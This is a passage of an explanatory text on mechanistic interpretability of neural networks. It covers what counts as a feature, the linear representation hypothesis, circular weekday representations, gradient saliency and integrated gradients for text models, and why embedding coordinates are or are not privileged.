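### Vehicle and content

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) use a distinction that philosophers routinely make to explain some of the confusion. The vehicle of a representation is the internal thing that represents something, such as a neuron or a direction. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. In the two-number model, the direction (0.6, 0.8) is a vehicle, and its content is dislike.

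Recent papers use "feature" both for what is represented (the content) and for what represents it (the vehicle). *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) defines features as human-interpretable properties that activations encode, which makes them contents. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word for a unit of a sparse autoencoder, which is at best a vehicle and lies outside the language model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space, but its next sentence says that individual neurons may represent them. That sentence seems to treat features as contents, because a neuron can represent a concept but it makes little sense to say that it represents a direction.

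This can lead people to argue when they agree. Suppose one researcher says dislike is a non-linear feature, because no weighted sum of word counts can handle "not bad" or sarcasm. Another says it is linear, because a single direction in the residual stream tracks it. Both can be right, because the first is describing how the content depends on the text and the second is describing the vehicle. Elhage and colleagues similarly say that in their theory, features are almost certainly non-linear functions of the input, and only the step from features to activations is linear.

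The question "Do these two models have the same feature?" is ambiguous in the same way. Two models could both represent dislike, one with a neuron and the other with a direction across thousands of coordinates. They would then represent the same content with different types of vehicle. Also, only vehicles can be polysemantic, because a property such as being a cat doesn't have several meanings.

The distinction also allows for error. When the eye latent was somewhat active on a dog's ears, we could say that its content is "eye" and that it misrepresented the ears, or that its content is something broader, such as "small shape near the top of a face". Philosophers disagree about what fixes a representation's content. Candidates include the inputs that activate it, the behaviour it produces and its relations to other representations. For Williams and colleagues, a vehicle must also have the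 function of carrying its content and thereby helping to produce suitable behaviour, so correlation with eyes would not be enough.

Some disagreements remain even when everyone uses the words carefully. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and components of circuits as things researchers call features. All of these are vehicles, and the paper attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level for analysing a network.

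### The linear representation hypothesis

The most influential claim about vehicles is the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Elhage and colleagues gave it, each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and when several features are present with strengths xᵢ, the activation vector is

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

In the two-number model, the vector at " movie" is such a sum: (7, 1) = 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 5 × (0.8, −0.6).

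Barez and colleagues distinguish strong and weak versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, directions are the best representation of every concept, so a sum like this approximately describes the whole activation. In the weak version, only some concepts have such directions. For those concepts, the dot product of the activation and the direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation shifts the model's behaviour accordingly.

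Elhage and colleagues give several reasons to expect linear representations. Most of a network's computation consists of weighted sums. A neuron that compares its input with a pattern of weights naturally produces a larger number when the match is better, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step. What the network learns about a direction may also carry over to unfamiliar combinations of features.

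It helps to see what a non-linear representation would look like. Elhage and colleagues describe a way to pack two numbers between 0 and 1, x and y, into one number t:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

where Z is a whole number and the brackets mean rounding down. With Z = 10, x = 0.73 and y = 0.4, we get t = (7 + 0.4)/10 = 0.74. The first decimal place holds a rounded x, and the rest holds y. No direction corresponds to y here. Raising t from 0.74 to 0.78 raises y from 0.4 to 0.8, but raising it slightly further, to 0.80, resets y to 0 and changes x. Elhage and colleagues doubt that models do this often, because it is probably hard to learn and a model would have to spend many neurons on unpacking the numbers before it could use them.

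Whether a representation is linear also depends on which properties we count as features. In the egg-and-cube network, colour and shape each have a direction, but no single direction can pick out both objects with the property "red egg or blue cube". Their vectors, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), point in opposite directions, so if one measures high along some direction, the other measures equally low. This property is therefore a non-linear feature if we count it as a feature at all, rather than as a by-product of colour and shape.

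In the discussion of the LessWrong post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a feature is a direction with a specific function in the model. The strong feature hypothesis is that every mechanism in the model has a useful description in terms of such features. A mechanism that is difficult to describe this way would count against the hypothesis. According to the same discussion, though, people could save the hypothesis by making the definition of a feature vaguer, which makes it hard to refute.

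### Features that need more than one dimension

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, challenged the idea that every feature is a single direction. They define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to some of the possible inputs, and then ask when a feature with two or more numbers is really several smaller ones. They call it reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, it meets either of two conditions:

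- The parts are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude are their example, since knowing one tells us little about the other.
- The parts are never active together. Breeds of dog are an example, if each breed has its own axis and a dog has only one breed.

A feature that meets neither condition is irreducible. Real data rarely fit such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to meeting each one.

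The definition can allow more than one way to split a feature. If the four objects in the egg-and-cube network are equally common, colour and shape are independent, so the pair of coordinates reduces to colour and shape. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one new axis is non-zero only for red cubes and blue eggs, and the other only for red eggs and blue cubes. The new axes are never active together, so the same pair also reduces to these two much stranger features.

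The best-known example from Engels and colleagues is the days of the week. They grouped similar SAE latents from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and looked at the activations that each group reconstructed. In one group, the seven days lay in order around a circle. The months formed another circle. A circle needs two dimensions, and knowing a day's position on one axis narrows down its position on the other, so the axes are not independent. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days ranked 9th and the months 28th on their measures. They couldn't tell whether the other high-ranking groups were features they had failed to interpret.

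The paper started an argument about whether these circles are "non-linear". Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), traced the argument to the 2022 definition, which combined two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they are linear in the mathematical sense, so features combine by addition and a feature intensifies by scaling. A circle can satisfy the second claim without the first. Tuesday is a direction from the centre, a stronger "Tuesday" lies further out in that direction, and a change of day is a change of angle. Olah considers the second claim much more important, because most methods would need little change to handle multidimensional features. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the second sense.

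Olah suggested that continuity would be a reason not to call the circle seven one-dimensional features, even though every point on it gives a direction. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the positions between the days mean something, and seven separate features would miss it. Engels and colleagues had seen a hint of this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on" a day moved the activation towards the next day and "very early on" moved it towards the previous day.

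Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the idea more thoroughly in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" and found the same shifts, but the shifts were small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. When they pushed the activation halfway to the next day, the model's predicted departure time for a train changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by more than an hour.

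Gupta and colleagues also tested sentences that were uncertain about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". The activation moved inwards along the spoke of one day, although we might have expected a position between the two days. In ordinary web text, the surrounding words shifted the activations for all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted that shift, the activations fell into seven clusters.

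The weekday circle now looks more like seven states than a continuous feature by Olah's test, but it is still irreducible by the measures of Engels and colleagues, which do not require continuity. Gupta and colleagues point out that days are discrete to begin with, so their result may not extend to colour or other properties that vary smoothly.

The number of characters in a line of text comes closer to such a property. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters the current line contains, though it receives only tokens. The researchers averaged the residual stream for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, or one-dimensional manifold, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation.

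A weighted sum of the coordinates could predict the count very well, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). A good linear prediction shows only that a direction tracks the property. The full representation may have more dimensions, so this result doesn't establish that the model stores the count along a single direction.

Gurnee and colleagues also found ten learned units, similar to SAE latents, that divide the curve among them. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and usually two are active at a time. The curve neurons in InceptionV1 form the same kind of family.

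### One decomposition or several

The line-breaking study describes the same activations in two ways, as ten units or as one curve, and Gurnee and colleagues treat both as valid. The units are a good starting point because an algorithm can find them without a researcher specifying what to look for, but they break the computation into many small pieces and interactions, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". The curve is simpler and shows more clearly how the model compares the character count with the line width. However, a researcher first has to guess that the model is counting characters, and most concepts have no obvious quantity to put on a curve.

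Many researchers nonetheless hope for a single correct decomposition. Engels and colleagues write that the field ultimately aims to turn a model's computations into programs that people can formally verify, and that this requires the model's "ground truth" variables. There is good reason for this hope, because a description that fits every input tested so far can still differ from what the network computes and may fail on new inputs, as the list of twenty pictures would.

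Williams and colleagues think that the search for what they call the "One True Decomposition" rests on an unexamined assumption that there is a single correct way to divide a model into parts. Biologists explain the firing of a nerve cell by the opening and closing of ion channels, and explain larger systems by the firing of nerve cells, without treating either level as the only real one. Similarly, researchers who want to control a model's outputs may need to divide it differently from researchers who want to predict how it will generalise. A common complaint about sparse autoencoders is that larger ones split a feature into finer ones. Williams and colleagues argue that this isn't necessarily a failure if there is no single correct set of features.

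I think they are right that several descriptions can be correct, but a description can also be wrong. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked "What month is six months after August?", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same neurons it uses for ordinary addition, then converts 14 to February. It would therefore be wrong to say that the model rotates halfway around a circle of months, though this was a natural guess because models represent months in a circle.

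When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's internal state into a plain addition problem, the model answered with the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never with a month. The method worked even on questions the model gets wrong. For "twenty months after October", the internal sum was often the correct 30, so the error came from converting 30 to a month.

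The circle still has a role, since Engels and colleagues had changed the answers of a closely related model, Llama 3 8B, by moving the starting month around its circle. So the circle represents the month mentioned in the question, which makes it a feature in the looser sense. But it is not the variable in which the model does the addition.

The three explanations of the modular-addition network fit the same pattern. The explanations that it multiplies and that it approximates an integral are both correct, at different levels of detail. The third, that it subtracts two squares, is wrong because the neurons don't work that way, although that method would also have produced the right answers.

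## What does saliency on embedding dimensions measure?

Saliency is the size of a gradient, so if a dimension of the embedding of "hate" has high saliency in "I hate the movie", a small change to that dimension would change the sentiment score a lot. This doesn't imply that the dimension contributed a lot to the score, and Li and colleagues' own study contains a counterexample.

### From pixels to words

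The method comes from image models. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a class score, such as the score for "dog". They started from a model that computes the score as a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. In that model, pixels with large weights, positive or negative, matter most. A deep network does not compute a weighted sum, but for images very close to a given one it behaves roughly as if it did:

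S(x) ≈ w · x + b

In this first-order Taylor approximation, w is the gradient of the score at the given image and b is a constant. Simonyan and colleagues used the absolute value of each entry of w as the saliency, because small changes to the pixels with the largest absolute values affect the score the most. A colour pixel has three entries, for red, green and blue, and they kept the largest absolute value.

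*Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (Denil, Demiraj and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to text a year before Li and colleagues did. It scored the words and sentences of movie reviews and built summaries from the highest-scoring sentences. A follow-up, *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014), tested such summaries with a separate sentiment classifier. The classifier was right on 83.0% of full reviews, 82.8% of summaries with a fifth of the sentences, and 73.2% of summaries of the same size made from random sentences.

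Li and colleagues instead looked at the separate dimensions of each word. For a sentence with embeddings e and correct class c, the saliency of dimension i of a word is

|∂S_c/∂eᵢ|

where S_c is the network's score for class c. When they describe their heatmaps, however, they refer to the derivative of the loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces. The difference matters. With two classes and the usual loss, its gradient is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong class, so all the saliencies in a sentence shrink as the network becomes more confident. We can then compare words within a sentence, but not the brightness of two heatmaps.

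With a language model, a researcher has to choose which token's logit to explain. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the word that comes next in a story, even if the model predicted a different one. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) uses the model's own top prediction. The choice can change the result. For example, when Li and colleagues trained a network to repeat its input, the input words around "hate" had more saliency when the next word to produce was "hate" than when it was "movie".

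### Three sentences about a movie

Li and colleagues trained three networks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 11,855 sentences from film reviews with a sentiment label on every phrase. The embeddings and the hidden state, the vector that carries information from one word to the next, each had 60 dimensions. One of the networks, a bidirectional LSTM, reads the sentence forwards and backwards.

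| Network | Accuracy with five classes | Accuracy with two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 42.9% | 85.0% |
| LSTM | 46.9% | 87.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 48.8% | 87.8% |

Each heatmap has one row per word, with one cell per embedding dimension. For "I hate the movie", the row for "hate" has high saliency in all three networks. It stands out least in the simple network and most in the bidirectional LSTM, where the other words have almost no saliency. In the longer sentence "I hate the movie that I saw last night", "hate" still stands out, but in the simple network many words unrelated to sentiment also have high saliency.

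Suppose a classifier in the two-number model scores a text by measuring each word's embedding along the dislike direction, (0.6, 0.8), and adding the results. Raising the first number of any word's embedding by 0.01 raises the score by 0.006. The gradient is therefore (0.6, 0.8) for "hate", "love" and "movie", so all the rows of the heatmap are identical, even though "hate" adds 5 to the score and "movie" adds nothing. The rows in Li and colleagues' heatmaps differ because their networks don't simply add up a score for each word, so the effect of changing a word's embedding depends on the word and its context.

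Li and colleagues also write that certain dimensions mark negation in a "surprisingly localist" way. They base this claim on plots of the 60 values that represent a phrase, not on saliency. In these plots, some dimensions reverse when the phrase contains a negation, though Li and colleagues say this pattern is less clear than the one for intensifiers such as "a lot". A saliency heatmap could not have shown that a dimension marks negation, because it contains no information about what, if anything, a dimension stands for.

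Koupaee and Wang (2018), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP*, made the same kind of heatmap for a convolutional network and read each cell as the prediction's sensitivity to one embedding dimension. They pointed out that the heatmap reveals little about the network's structure, because each score combines the effects of all the filters.

### A clause with almost no saliency

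The third sentence was "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In the simple recurrent network, the saliency is on "the plot is interesting", and "I hate the movie" has almost none. The network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, though anyone who read saliency as contribution would expect it to choose positive.

The network had not forgotten the first clause by the end of the sentence, despite the clause's low saliency. When Li and colleagues gave it "though the plot is interesting" by itself, it confidently called this positive, so the first clause must have turned a positive judgement into a very negative one. Lost information was a possible explanation for the low saliency because recurrent networks often have trouble learning from distant words. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by some factor for every word it passes on the way back, and if these factors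 are small, early words end up with almost no gradient. This is called the vanishing gradient problem.

They suggest that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly non-linear networks. We can see how this might happen in an invented network whose memory is a single number h. At each word, the network updates it by

new h = tanh(2 × old h + x)

where x is the input from the current word, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose x is 3 for "hate" and 0 for every other word. Then h jumps to 0.995 at "hate" and is still 0.96 seven words later, at the end of the sentence. Without "hate" it would have stayed at 0, so this word is responsible for the whole final value.

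But tanh is almost flat at 3, so a slight change to the input from "hate" barely changes h, and each later word shrinks the effect to about a sixth of its size. By the end of the sentence, the gradient is about 0.00000003. The network retains "hate" well because its memory settles at a stable value that small disturbances don't shift, and this stability also makes the saliency almost zero.

Jiwei Li, the first author, soon moved away from the method. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) criticised the earlier study for its "overly strong assumption" that the score is a linear combination of the inputs. Instead, they set a dimension or a whole word to zero and measured how the log-probability of the correct label changed. Erasing words this way can also reveal which ones mislead a network. For example, their bidirectional LSTM did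 better on "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" without the word "bonehead".

### Sensitivity and contribution

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a model of two investments. It predicts the total capital in ten years as

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

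The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds $1.05 to the total if it goes into the first investment and $10 if it goes into the second. If someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000. We need the gradient to decide where to put the next dollar, and the gradient times the input to explain how much each investment contributed to the total.

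Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, make the same distinction for text. They use "sensitivity" for the gradient and "saliency" only for measures of contribution, so in their terms the heatmaps of Li and colleagues show sensitivity. Sensitivity has a less direct meaning for text than for money, because a slightly changed embedding usually doesn't match any token.

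Ancona and colleagues add that taking the absolute value hides whether an input is evidence for or against a class. Keeping the sign of the gradient doesn't fully solve this. In the two-number model, the gradient for "love" is positive in both dimensions, but its embedding is (−3, −4), so the word lowers the dislike score.

### Combining dimensions into a score for a word

Most users of these methods want one score per word, so they combine, or pool, the scores of each word's dimensions. The table shows the results of common pooling rules for the classifier that adds up dislike, where the gradient for each word is (0.6, 0.8).

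| Pooling rule | hate | love | movie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| L2 norm (root of the sum of squares) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Gradient times input | 5 | −5 | 0 |

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the L2 norm is the largest change in the score, per unit of distance, that a small shift of the embedding in any direction can cause. In Llama 3.2, for example, they use it to trace the prediction that a person is "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" to "the South".

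The sum is harder to justify. It gives the effect of raising all the dimensions by the same amount, and there is usually no reason to care about that direction. Opposite values also cancel, so a gradient of (0.6, −0.6) has a sum of zero even though the score is sensitive to both dimensions.

The sum, mean and maximum also depend on the choice of axes. If we rotate the axes of the two-number model so that dislike lies along the first one, and adjust the weights to match, the classifier gives every text the same score as before. The gradient becomes (1, 0), so the sum falls from 1.4 to 1 and the largest value rises from 0.8 to 1. The L2 norm is still 1, and gradient times input doesn't change either.

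Gradient times input multiplies each dimension's gradient by its value and adds up the products. Denil and colleagues derived this rule in their follow-up. We can think of a word's input to the network as a list with one place for each word in the vocabulary, containing a 1 at the word's own place and zeros elsewhere. The network multiplies this list by its table of embeddings to get the word's vector. The derivative of the score with respect to that 1 is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which is the rate at which the score changes as we scale the whole embedding. For "hate" it is 5, so making the embedding 1% longer raises the score by 0.05. If the score were linear, removing the word would lower it by exactly 5.

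The rules can disagree even about the direction of a word's influence. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, trained networks to recognise sepsis in artificial medical notes labelled by a known rule. The sum often gave a word the opposite sign from gradient times input. Gradient times input also found more of the words that determined the labels than the sum did.

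*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a BERT sentiment classifier. In one sentence, the token "eastwood" had the highest score by the L2 norm and the lowest by gradient times input. A developer checking whether the classifier relied on actors' names could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which method they used.

Gradient times input is still used, partly because it takes little compute. *ABLE* (2026) uses it to compare language models by how the words of a question affect each possible answer, citing as one reason that it needs only a single forward and backward pass.

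### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradient times input still depends on the gradient at one point, so it can miss an input's contribution where the score has levelled off. This levelling off is called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x rises from 0 to 1, the function rises from 0 to 1, and after that it stays at 1. If we add a second input, we can treat the two inputs as the dimensions of a small embedding:

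f = 1 − ReLU(1 − e₁) + 0.5e₂

At e = (2, 1), f is 1 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. A slight change to e₁ has no effect, because 1 − e₁ stays negative. The gradient is (0, 0.5), and multiplying it by the input also gives (0, 0.5), so both methods give e₁ a score of zero. But setting e₁ to 0 lowers f from 1.5 to 0.5, while setting e₂ to 0 lowers it only to 1.

To deal with this problem, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients. The method compares the input x with a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average for each dimension by the distance that the dimension has moved:

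IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the path covered. In our example, with a baseline of (0, 0), the path passes through the points (2α, α). The gradient for e₁ is 1 over the first half of the path, until e₁ reaches 1, and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and e₁ changes by 2, so the attribution for e₁ is 1. The gradient for e₂ is 0.5 along the whole path and e₂ changes by 1, so the attribution for e₂ is 0.5.

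These attributions, (1, 0.5), add up to 1.5, the value of f. In general, integrated gradients add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline, a property called completeness. Here the baseline's score is 0, so the difference is the whole score.

In practice, a program averages the gradient at a limited number of points, and we can use completeness to check whether there are enough. With five evenly spaced points, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the attribution for e₁ is 0.8 and the total is 1.3, which is 0.2 too low. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the error within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

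Completeness fixes the total but not how to divide it among the inputs. Suppose a score is the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. The first input is smaller all along the straight path from the baseline, so integrated gradients give it the whole score of 1. Another method raises the inputs from the baseline one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results, which gives each input 0.5. If we measure the effect of removing each input separately, both get 1, because the score falls to zero either way. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one of the first two answers is somewhat subjective.

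They argued for the straight path on the grounds that it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It proves that other sets of conditions do single out integrated gradients, but this only helps someone with independent reasons to want those conditions.

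*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no method that gives one number per input can both satisfy completeness and depend only on how the model behaves near the point being explained. Even a linear model has a weight for each input plus a constant, which is one more number than such a method can give. In the saturation example, the gradient correctly shows that small changes to e₁ have no effect at (2, 1), and integrated gradients correctly show that e₁ accounts for most of the score, but no single number for e₁ could show both.

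### The choice of baseline

A different baseline can give different attributions for the same input. If the baseline in the saturation example is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), e₁ moves only from 1 to 2, where f is flat, so its attribution falls from 1 to 0. The attributions are now (0, 0.5). They are still complete, because f is 1 at the new baseline and rises by only 0.5 from there to the input.

The scores of individual dimensions can change even when the word's total score does not. The table shows the attributions for "hate" in the classifier that adds up dislike.

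| Baseline | First dimension | Second dimension | Total for "hate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector (0, 0) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Embedding of "movie" (4, −3) | −0.6 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Embedding of "love" (−3, −4) | 3.6 | 6.4 | 10 |

The first dimension of "hate" raises the dislike score when compared with the zero vector, but lowers it when compared with "movie", because "movie" has a larger first number. A heatmap of these scores would therefore change colour in that cell even though the sentence, the model and the word's total stayed the same.

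For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline, since it contains no objects and usually has a score near zero. Text has no obvious equivalent. They suggest setting every embedding to zero because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, but they admit that a row of zero vectors does not correspond to any valid text.

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers four baselines for RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT: zeros, the average embedding, the mask token used to hide words during training, and the padding token used to fill up short inputs. It leaves the start and end tokens unchanged in each baseline so that they get no attribution.

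The mask token, which stands for a hidden word, is an attractive baseline if the model saw it in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it for a model trained to fill in hidden words, and argues that models trained only to predict the next token have no equivalent. They never learned to treat zero vectors or padding tokens as missing information, so their outputs on these inputs may not mean much. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* nonetheless replaces the user's text with padding tokens, and *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* uses its software's default baseline.

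The evidence is mixed on whether integrated gradients work better than simpler scores in current models. *GrAInS* (2025) found them the most reliable of three gradient methods. Liu and colleagues instead compared methods by removing the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how much less likely the correct next token became. The L2 norm of the gradient did better in all four comparisons on Llama 3.2 models and in three of four on Gemma 3, while integrated gradients did better in all four on Qwen2.5. Liu and colleagues suggest the best method may depend on the model's architecture.

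## Do the individual dimensions of an embedding mean anything?

Mathematically, we would expect the individual dimensions of an embedding to mean nothing in particular, because we can replace all of them with different ones, adjust the weights to match, and get a model with exactly the same outputs. Trained models depart from this expectation in a few dimensions with extreme values, and much less in the rest.

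### The same model in different coordinates

In the two-number model earlier, we moved dislike onto the first axis and adjusted the classifier's weights, and every text kept its score. That change turns "hate" from (3, 4) into (5, 0), so the first number now measures dislike exactly.

Elhage and colleagues gave the general argument for word embeddings in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Multiply every embedding x by a matrix M that has an inverse, and multiply the weights W that come next by that inverse:

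(W M⁻¹)(M x) = W x

The model computes the same function, but its coordinates are completely different. Elhage and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to expect one dimension of a word embedding to differ from any other direction. They call such a coordinate system non-privileged.

In a transformer, every layer reads from the residual stream and writes to it, so the adjustment has to be made throughout the model. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that this works for orthogonal matrices, which rotate or mirror a space without changing lengths or angles. They rotate the embeddings, undo the rotation in the weights each layer uses to read from the stream, reapply it in the weights the layer uses to write, and finally undo it before the logits.

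The proof depends on the rescaling step between layers. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by a measure of its length, which a rotation doesn't change. Older models use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of all the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which doesn't change the output.

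Engineers already use rotation to compress models. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the stream of Llama 2 70B so that some coordinates hardly varied, then deleted those coordinates. This removed up to 25% of the parameters, and the model kept 99% of its performance on their test tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotation to spread out unusually large values, so that each number fits into four bits.

### What a change of axes does to saliency

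Suppose a word has the embedding (2, 1), and the gradient of the score at that point is (1, 0), so only the first dimension has any saliency. The table shows what happens if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, or double all the numbers on the first axis, and adjust the next weights to keep the model's output the same.

| Coordinates | Embedding | Gradient | L2 norm of gradient | Gradient times input, by dimension | Total |
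|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | (0.71, 2.12) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | (0.5, 1.5) | 2 |
| First axis doubled | (4, 1) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (2, 0) | 2 |

After the rotation, both dimensions have the same saliency. A heatmap with one cell per dimension would show one bright cell for the original model and two equal cells for the rotated one, although both models compute the same function. With 60 dimensions, some rotation would put all of a word's saliency into a single cell, and another would spread it evenly over the whole row. If we instead multiply the gradient by the input, the rotation raises the second dimension's contribution from nothing to three quarters of the total.

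Scores for whole words depend less on the choice of coordinates than scores for single dimensions do. The L2 norm of the gradient stays the same under any rotation. Gradient times input, summed over a word's dimensions, stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. A word's total under integrated gradients does too, provided the baseline is transformed along with the input, because the straight path between them stays straight.

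The L2 norm of a word's gradient depends on the scale of each axis, which can be arbitrary. Recurrent networks like those of Li and colleagues feed the embeddings directly into a weight matrix, so rescaling an axis doesn't change the output if the weights compensate. But it does change the gradient. Suppose one word has the gradient (1, 0) and another has (0, 0.8). If we double the scale of the first axis, the gradient along it halves, so the norms go from 1 and 0.8 to 0.5 and 0.8, and the second word now has the larger norm. In a transformer with RMSNorm, the L2 norm is less arbitrary, because rescaling one axis changes the length that the model divides by, and therefore the output.

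### Axes that the architecture makes special

The rotation argument fails wherever a model applies a non-linear function to each coordinate separately. For example, a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the layer leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. No adjustment of the next layer's weights can correct for this difference on all inputs.

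Elhage and colleagues call a coordinate system a privileged basis when the architecture makes its axes special in this way, and they usually use the word "neuron" only for such axes. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 and the units inside a transformer's MLP blocks are neurons in this sense. The 2015 claim about negation dimensions also concerned a privileged basis, because a recurrent network applies a non-linear function to each coordinate when it computes the vector for a phrase.

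The coordinates of a transformer's residual stream have no such function. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns about as often for random directions as for BERT's own coordinates, as we would expect if the coordinates are arbitrary.

### Large values on single coordinates

Yet researchers kept finding coordinates of the residual stream that clearly stood out. Tim Dettmers had reported that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. This should not happen if models store information along random directions, because a large value along a random direction would spread over all the coordinates. In a stream of 1,280 dimensions, each would receive only about 1/36 of it.

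Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of that width. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates took extreme values at some point. To measure the effect without choosing a cut-off, they used kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ / (average of (x − μ)²)²

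Here x runs over the coordinates of one activation vector and μ is their average. They expect a kurtosis of 3, the value for a normal distribution, if each feature lies along a random direction. The fourth power makes kurtosis very sensitive to single large values. If 1,279 coordinates are normally distributed and one more is 20 times their standard deviation, the kurtosis is about 74.

The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3. Applying a random rotation to the same activations reduced it to almost exactly 3. The paper then tests three possible causes of the high kurtosis.

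- LayerNorm treats coordinates separately in small ways. They trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that does not, and its activations had tails at least as heavy.
- Computers store numbers with limited precision, so keeping large and small values in separate coordinates might help. But when they rotated the finished model, its loss hardly changed.
- Training itself might depend on the axes. They trained a model that rotated its activations every time a layer read from the stream or wrote to it, using one fixed rotation. The model learned as well as before. The stream had a kurtosis of 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates the layers computed with.

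So the large values appear along whichever coordinates the model uses to store its weights. They therefore suspected that the cause was Adam, the most common optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), though they did not consider this proved.

Plain gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so it takes the same step whichever axes we use. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so a weight with small gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients.

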